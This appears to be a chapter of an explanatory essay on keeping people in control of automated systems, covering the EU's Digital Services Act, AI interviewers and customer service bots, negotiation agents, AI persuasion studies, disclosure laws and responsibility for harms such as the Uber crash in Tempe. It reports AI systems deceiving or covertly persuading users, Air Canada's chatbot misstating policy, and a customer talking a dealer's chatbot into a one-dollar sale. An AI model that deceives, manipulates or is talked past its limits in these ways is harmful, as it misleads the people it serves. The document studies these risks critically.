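The European Union's Digital Services Act, or DSA, has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It gives users several means of control:

- **Reasons.** A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user why, and whether it used automation.
- **Appeals.** Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide it solely by automated means. Users can also go to an outside dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.
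- **Parameters.** A platform must explain in plain language the main criteria its recommendations use and any options for changing them.
- **A feed without profiling.** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use a profile of the user.

Small companies are exempt from most of these duties. Each year, the largest platforms must also assess the risks they create for society and pay for an independent audit.

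The feed without profiling lets a user refuse the company's guess about what she wants, but doesn't let her state her own objective. The duty to explain the parameters is also limited. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann warns that X's newer code is less transparent than it may look, because a large trained model now selects the posts. Earlier versions openly included measurements about Elon Musk's posts.

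Platforms must send their reasons for moderation decisions to a public database. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million entries from its first months in 2023 and found that platforms had detected and decided most cases automatically. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automation. Differences that large probably reflect how companies report their decisions as well as how they moderate.

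According to the Commission, users have appealed about 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. That rate covers only appealed decisions, so it can differ from the error rate across all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them (10%) wrongly. If users appeal 45 of the wrong removals and 105 of the right ones, a perfect reviewer reverses 45 of 150, or 30%, and the other 55 wrong removals stand. To learn its error rate, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of all its decisions, appealed or not.

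### Whether these duties amount to control

Critics say that such duties produce paperwork, and the European Commission has supplied some evidence for this. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), it said that the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that the company had described the risk each year without doing enough about it. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

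The first fine also concerned transparency. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission fined X in December 2025 for deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate register of adverts, among other breaches. The Commission didn't publish the decision. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the public saw it only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

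In 2026, enforcement dealt more directly with what the systems do. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, reports a €550 million fine for AliExpress, partly because the shopping site had not properly assessed how its recommendations spread illegal products. It also quotes the Commission's preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook are addictive by design. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". This would change the system's objective for every user, including those who never open the settings. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

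Meta's reporting and appeal tools are becoming easier to use. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes commitments that the Commission made binding on November 30. Within four months, Meta must let people reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. This matters because a right that takes 20 clicks to exercise is of little use. Users who appeal against a removal or demotion will also get a text box for their argument and can attach three files. But Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

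The other objection is that legal pressure makes platforms remove too much. A platform that knows about an illegal post and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability, while wrongly removing a lawful post usually costs it little. Suppose the first mistake costs €9 on average and the second €1. If *p* is the probability that a post is illegal, removing it is cheaper when

*p* × 9 > (1 − *p*) × 1,

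that is, when *p* is above 10%. The platform would then remove posts that are almost 90% likely to be lawful. If appeals raised the cost of a wrongful removal to €3, the threshold would rise to 25%.

Easy appeals therefore protect even people who never use them, as long as the platform loses something when its removals are reversed. The public database can't show how many lawful posts disappear, because it records what platforms removed and the reason they gave, but not whether a court would have agreed. Outside researchers could estimate the number by having lawyers judge a random sample of removed posts, but only if platforms keep those posts and let researchers see them.

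## Keep control when systems talk to people on someone's behalf

Automated systems now answer customers, interview job applicants, bargain over prices and write people's emails. People can object to what these systems tell them, which they can't do with posts that a feed never shows them. But they usually didn't choose the system, can't change its instructions and may not realise it is a machine.

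### Three interests in one conversation

Suppose the housing office lets a system answer its telephone. A tenant rings at eleven at night because water is dripping through her ceiling. The office, as delegator, wants to avoid a needless €150 emergency call-out. The tenant wants the water stopped. The man upstairs, whose washing machine may be the cause, isn't on the line, but he has an interest in not having his door forced on a guess.

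Often one answer suits all three, such as asking the tenant to knock upstairs while the system rings the duty officer. Their interests conflict if the system talks her into waiting until morning. The office saves €150, but the ceiling may come down, and the call log shows a short conversation with no complaint.

A system that writes for one person can also make commitments that affect others. If a manager lets an agent answer her email, it might accept a client's Friday deadline. The client will rely on that promise, and her team will have to keep it. She can protect herself by reading the reply before it goes out, but this protects her team only if she considers how the deadline affects them.

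### Job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI system that interviews job applicants by voice. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the AI was the recruitment firm's own system, and the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, advertised in 48 postings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that, of 70,884 applications, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, the AI, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or to the AI.

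In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. If 100 of every 1,000 applicants got offers after human interviews, 112 would get them after AI interviews.

An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that 18% more applicants started work after AI-led interviews than after human ones, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Both figures count all applicants. Among those who started, about the same share stayed for the month in both groups, and the people hired after AI-led interviews were no less productive.

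The transcripts suggest that recruiters made more offers because the AI interviewed applicants more consistently, while still responding to individual answers, and collected more information relevant to hiring. When dozens of people conduct interviews, an applicant's two years working in a shop may come up only if the interviewer happens to ask.

Nearly four in five applicants given the choice picked the AI interviewer, possibly for convenience, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Applicants found its voice less natural, and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review its interview notes, which reduces the saving from using AI.

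The experiment supports delegating the interview questions, but it did not test a system that chooses whom to hire. It also can't show what happens when employers require more interviews because each one is cheap. Suppose an employer with five vacancies invites 1,000 people and 250 complete a half-hour interview. The applicants have spent 125 hours, at almost no cost to the employer, and 245 of them don't get a job.

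### Customer service and the requests that get stuck

AI agents at the New Zealand telecommunications company One NZ resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, according to MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*. The briefing uses material the company approved and doesn't define "resolve".

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach one. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, attributes the change to complicated cases that needed experts. *Where will call center workers go* mentions other companies that dismissed call centre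 workers and rehired them soon after.

An invented example shows how a company could misjudge the number of people it needs. Each month it receives 7,000 simple questions, which take staff four minutes each, and 3,000 complicated ones, which take 15 minutes each. Its system resolves 80% of the simple questions and 15% of the complicated ones.

| | Simple | Complicated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions received | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
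| Resolved by the system | 5,600 | 450 | 6,050 |
| Left for staff | 1,400 | 2,550 | 3,950 |
| Staff hours without the system | 467 | 750 | 1,217 |
| Staff hours with it | 93 | 638 | 731 |

The system resolves 60% of the questions but saves only 40% of staff time. If the company cut its staff by 60%, the remaining staff would have 487 hours to do 731 hours of work. Their work would also be harder, because 65% of the questions they answer would be complicated, up from 30%.

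Requests get stuck for different reasons. If a customer's record is wrong, a system that relies on it will repeat the error to the customer, who knows it is wrong. Some customers need an exception that the system has no authority to grant. Others have a problem that involves two companies, such as a parcel that the shop has sent but the courier has never received. Sometimes the company would rather not satisfy the request, and a system that makes it tedious to cancel a subscription can look successful in the company's accounts.

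The last case also shows how "resolved" can mislead. Suppose the company counts a chat as resolved if the customer doesn't return to it within a day. Of the 6,050 such chats, 600 might be customers who gave up and 450 customers who telephoned instead. The true figure would then be 5,000, or 50%. The company could find many of the customers who telephoned by matching chats with later calls and letters. To estimate how many gave up, it would have to contact a sample of customers. It should report cancellations and refunds separately, because it gains most when customers give up on those.

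Call centre workers also have a stake in these systems. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of the workers who moved to other jobs found better-paid work in fields such as technical support or software.

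The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that this is partly because companies can move work between countries more easily when software helps with language. AI could therefore reduce the total number of these jobs while sending more of the remaining ones to the Philippines.

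### Negotiation

An agent can negotiate a better result for whoever it represents by finding a deal that helps both sides, or by taking a larger share of what they are dividing, which leaves the other party worse off.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a game that rewards trades that benefit both players. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Suppose one player values a green chip at 50 cents and a red one at 10, while another values green at 20 and red at 40. If the first player trades a red chip for the second player's green one, the first gains 40 cents and the second gains 20.

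Each person played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. The *Advisor* suggested a move that the player could change or ignore, the *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and the *Delegate* made a move that the player could not veto. Players could decline the help on any turn. Afterwards, they said which form of help they would choose if they played again.

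| | Would choose it again | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| No AI | 21% | (comparison) |

The gains are fractions of the maximum a group could have earned. Groups without AI reached 0.537, and access to the Delegate raised this to about 0.62. Most people preferred an arrangement that did not have the best average result.

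The evidence that the Delegate helped is weaker than it looks in the table. If the Delegate made no difference, a difference as large as 0.084 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That rises to about 10% after allowing for the three comparisons. The gain for individual players was smaller and uncertain. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to play without help.

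Zhu and colleagues think people lost some of the benefit by filtering the AI's advice. In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion created a joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for players' own offers. Players often replaced the suggestions with more cautious trades. But they had only 60 seconds a turn, of which the model used about ten. Nobody had told them that the AI could outperform people, so keeping the final say was sensible given what they knew.

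The other players seemed to benefit from the Delegate too. In those games, even the offers people made without AI created a joint gain of 3.11. The benefit to the other players may not carry over to haggling over the price of a used car, where any saving for the buyer is an equal loss for the seller.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Employees with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one didn't notice their disadvantage. People may therefore be satisfied with a system that negotiates poorly for them. Having two systems bargain over the same invented sale and comparing the prices would be safer than relying on their satisfaction.

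### Persuasion

A system that talks to people can change what they want. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is clear in principle, but the person talking to the system may not be able to tell which one it is using.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI systems moved their ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI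 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of its writing was wrong.

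Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to test covert persuasion during ordinary use. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinion by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

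The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. This rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, because people who did hear the arguments still shifted their views much less than those in the open conversation. Part of that gap may be due to timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

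Users exposed to covert persuasion were also more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

These results are reassuring about a general chatbot with a hidden political aim, but less so about a company's sales assistant. A customer who asks which phone contract to buy has raised the subject herself, and the assistant can discuss little else, so this case is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. The housing office should worry less about stray political remarks than about what its system tells tenants who ask whether they can claim compensation.

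Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. They may be hard to detect there because voters aren't randomly assigned to most campaigns. CBS News reports in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that American campaigns were already using AI to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them.

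### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. From December 2, 2026, providers of systems already on the market must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. An agent that answers a manager's email by itself would normally have to disclose that it is AI, but a manager who uses AI to draft a letter and sends it herself generally wouldn't have to disclose that she used it.

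Companies may not volunteer that a customer is talking to a machine. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start. Attitudes may have changed since then, as the applicants who chose an AI interviewer suggest.

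Telling people they are dealing with an AI doesn't make them much harder to persuade. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were, although most people believed the labels. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with an AI, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Disclosure is still useful because a customer who knows she is talking to a machine can ask for a person or check an important answer, but it can't replace limits on what the system may tell her.

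California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers systems that people use for company and excludes ordinary customer service bots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

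The reminders address a conflict of interest, because a company may earn more when a lonely teenager keeps talking. But a teenager who knows the chatbot is artificial may still be unable to stop. The duty to refer people in crisis will probably matter more, provided the system recognises the crisis.

### Limiting what the system may promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow this. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

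In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it fits the practical situation well, because customers can't tell which of a company's pages and programs to believe.

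The other party can also try to persuade a system to exceed its limits. In 2023 a customer got a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell a car for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the offer, but a system with authority to complete sales could have done more damage.

One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used that rule to decide which conversations to automate. The safest way to follow the rule is to have ordinary software copy the price from the company's records into the reply, so that the language model never writes it. The housing office could do the same with visit dates, and let the system call a date "booked" only after the calendar has accepted it.

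Instructions about accuracy can also limit persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When allowed to lie, the models could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to strengthen it. Such an instruction protects people only if whoever writes it wants them to have accurate information, and a selection of true statements can still mislead.

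### A person within reach, and a record

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, gives customers the right to speak to a person. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telecommunications. They have until December 28, 2026 to adapt. Companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and must answer 95% of telephone requests for a person within three minutes on average.

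The standard measures how fast a person answers, but not whether that person can help. A clerk who sees the same wrong record as the system and has no authority to change it can't solve the customer's problem. A company should therefore also measure how many people have to ring again after reaching a member of staff. There is little direct evidence on how much outcomes improve when customers can reach a person.

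Records let both sides establish what the system promised. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and without it the dispute might have depended on memory. Many customers won't think to take a screenshot, so a company should send them a copy of the conversation. It also needs to record which versions of the system and its instructions it was using, or it can't find others who got the same wrong answer.

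Customers can't detect bias from one conversation, because they don't see what the system tells others. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. An auditor could similarly ask the housing system about compensation in fluent and in broken English, and compare the answers.

### When a conversation must pass to a person

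The housing office should first list what the system may finish alone, such as giving opening hours, taking a repair request or rescheduling the caller's own visit. Anything else goes to a person. Even a conversation about a listed task must go to a person if any of these things happens.

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The caller asks for a person | "Can I talk to someone?", even in the first sentence |
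| Somebody may be in danger | Water near a light fitting, a smell of gas, talk of suicide |
| The caller disputes a record or an earlier answer | "Your plumber never came" |
| The caller needs a promise or exception outside the system's authority | A hotel room while the heating is off |
| The answer would seriously hurt the caller's interests | Refusing compensation, charging for damage |
| The outcome falls on someone who isn't in the conversation | Entering the flat upstairs |
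| The system has failed twice | A second useless answer, or a second call that week about the same fault |

The office can use the cost rule to decide whether to add new kinds of request to the list. A ten-minute call costs about €4 of staff time, at €200 for an eight-hour day. If a wrong answer about bin collection costs a tenant €2, having a person answer isn't worth the expense. But if a tenant who is wrongly told she may stop paying rent during a dispute could lose €2,000, a person should answer whenever the system's chance of error is more than 0.2 percentage points higher than the person's (4 / 2,000). The calculation has to include losses to the tenant and anyone else affected, because an office that counted only its own losses would automate too much.

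The person who takes over needs the transcript and the authority to settle the matter, so the caller doesn't have to start again. They should also check the facts with the caller, since the system's summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the handover.

Suppose the line receives 3,000 calls a month and the handover rules pass 12% of them to staff. At ten minutes each, those 360 calls take 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. The two remaining housing staff have half a day left after their safety requests, escalated repairs and samples. The office must pay for more staff time before the line opens, including someone to take calls at eleven at night. If it can't, it should have the system handle fewer kinds of call. Narrowing the handover rules instead would save time mainly by leaving difficult callers with the machine.

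Before the line opens, colleagues can call it with invented problems. One might report a small leak and mention a wet light fitting only when asked. If the system books a visit for the following week without asking, the office needs to add that question to every call about water and repeat the test.

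## Settle who answers for the outcome

Suppose the housing line treats a burst pipe as a small leak, and two days later the ceiling falls on the tenant. She will want someone to explain what happened, pay for the damage and protect the next tenant. She may also want anyone who was careless to take the blame. The office manager may be able to explain, the city's insurer may pay, and perhaps only the software company can correct the fault. But if each of them can plausibly say that one of the others was in charge, she may get none of these things.

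### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. With an ordinary machine, the instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

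A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, uses these records to steer, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. A machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors even if its makers did everything right. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

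The usual reply is that people can be responsible for choosing a process whose results they can't predict. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Similarly, the lift company can foresee that its lift will strand somebody, even if it can't foresee whom, and could add a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

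When a system causes harm that careful people had no reason to expect, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but Matthias pointed out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. Somebody can still have a duty to explain the accident and prevent another. And a company that hardly tested its system can't use its ignorance as an excuse, because it chose not to find out.

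### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied instead on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

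Rules can make this kind of blame almost automatic. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an autopilot disconnects as designed and the crew then loses control, as happened on Air France Flight 447, only the pilots have failed under these standards.

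Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the press blamed the computer, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. An organisation therefore has good reason not to name a culprit in its first press release.

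Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her concept helps us ask who else had control, but it doesn't show how much blame an operator deserves.

### Meaningful human control

Governments and campaigners debating autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

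Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so its behaviour changes when they do. One system that failed to do this was software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. It got the answers right, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on past cases therefore don't establish tracking. The housing office could test for it by changing one fact at a time, such as adding a wet light fitting to an old request, and checking whether the date changes.

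The relevant reasons can come from someone other than the person using the system. A driverless car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is late. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and is guilty because of that control.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it carefully, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition isn't met because no single person meets both parts.

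By this standard, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, despite being in the loop, while someone who set sensible limits a week earlier may have it. The conditions leave room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law.

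### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

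| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for jaywalkers, although its safety drivers had occasionally encountered them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. During that second, the car travelled about 60 feet without warning Vasquez. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which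 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The software failed the tracking condition. A careful driver who saw something large moving into the road would slow down before working out what it was, but the car's response depended on how the software classified the object. The software did respond to Uber's wish to avoid needless hard braking, but that mattered much less than Herzberg's life.

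Uber relied on Vasquez to make up for this. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez therefore had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who lacked the information they needed.

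The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

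Whether the tracing condition was met depends on how strictly one reads it. Vasquez knew she was supposed to intervene. Uber had designed the limits on braking and counted on the driver to compensate for them. The foreseeable danger was that the driver would stop watching a car that wouldn't brake hard. Somebody at Uber could probably have understood this, which may be enough on a lenient reading. On a stricter reading, somebody must have had the job of understanding it. Organisations should use the stricter reading, because they can check before an accident whether anyone has that job.

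The crash is a poor example of Matthias's gap. People had chosen the rules about jaywalkers, tracking history and braking, and Uber changed them all afterwards. The company told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer argued that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Both were right, and her conviction can be fair even though it punished only the person nearest the crash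 and not those who had removed the other safeguards.

### When a score counts as a decision

The law can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

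An organisation might try to avoid these duties by having someone sign off on whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that it just supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. But a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, and the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

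The court was concerned that borrowers would otherwise have nobody who could explain their score. The lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it, and the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't formally decided anything. The housing office could create the same problem if it bought urgency scores from a software company and its staff nearly always followed them. If a delay could seriously harm a tenant, a court might treat the scoring as the decision.

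The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, partly so that companies can more easily rely on the exception for contracts. Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. This approach relies more on people to complain, so it does little for those who are too ill or too busy to do so.

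The British rules on automated decisions apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in making the decision. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent enough to challenge the system and influential enough to affect senior managers' decisions. Like the EDPS checklist, its guidance calls for records of overrides and suggests ways to test reviewers.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit, between the supplier and the organisation using the system. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so someone there must have permission to stop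 the system.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation that buys a system now could write the same duties into the contract, which would also let it demand information about hidden limits, like the one-second delay in Uber's car.

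### Who pays

Someone injured by a machine may find it almost impossible to prove that a particular programmer was careless. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, many injured people won't have to prove that anyone was at fault, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026.

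The Directive also deals with part of Matthias's problem. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if it still controlled the product, for instance through software updates. Most countries still allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so part of the problem remains.

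Matthias's stranded executive would get nothing under this law, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. It also doesn't cover discrimination. The tenant under the fallen ceiling could claim for her injuries if the housing software was defective. If the software worked as described but the office used it for requests it wasn't meant to handle, she would have to claim under other law, such as negligence.

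A California law in force since January 1, 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Like the tribunal's reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada, the law stops a company from blaming its own software as if it were a separate party. It doesn't decide who pays, because defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the system didn't cause it or that someone else was partly to blame.

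A Florida jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between Tesla and the driver. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

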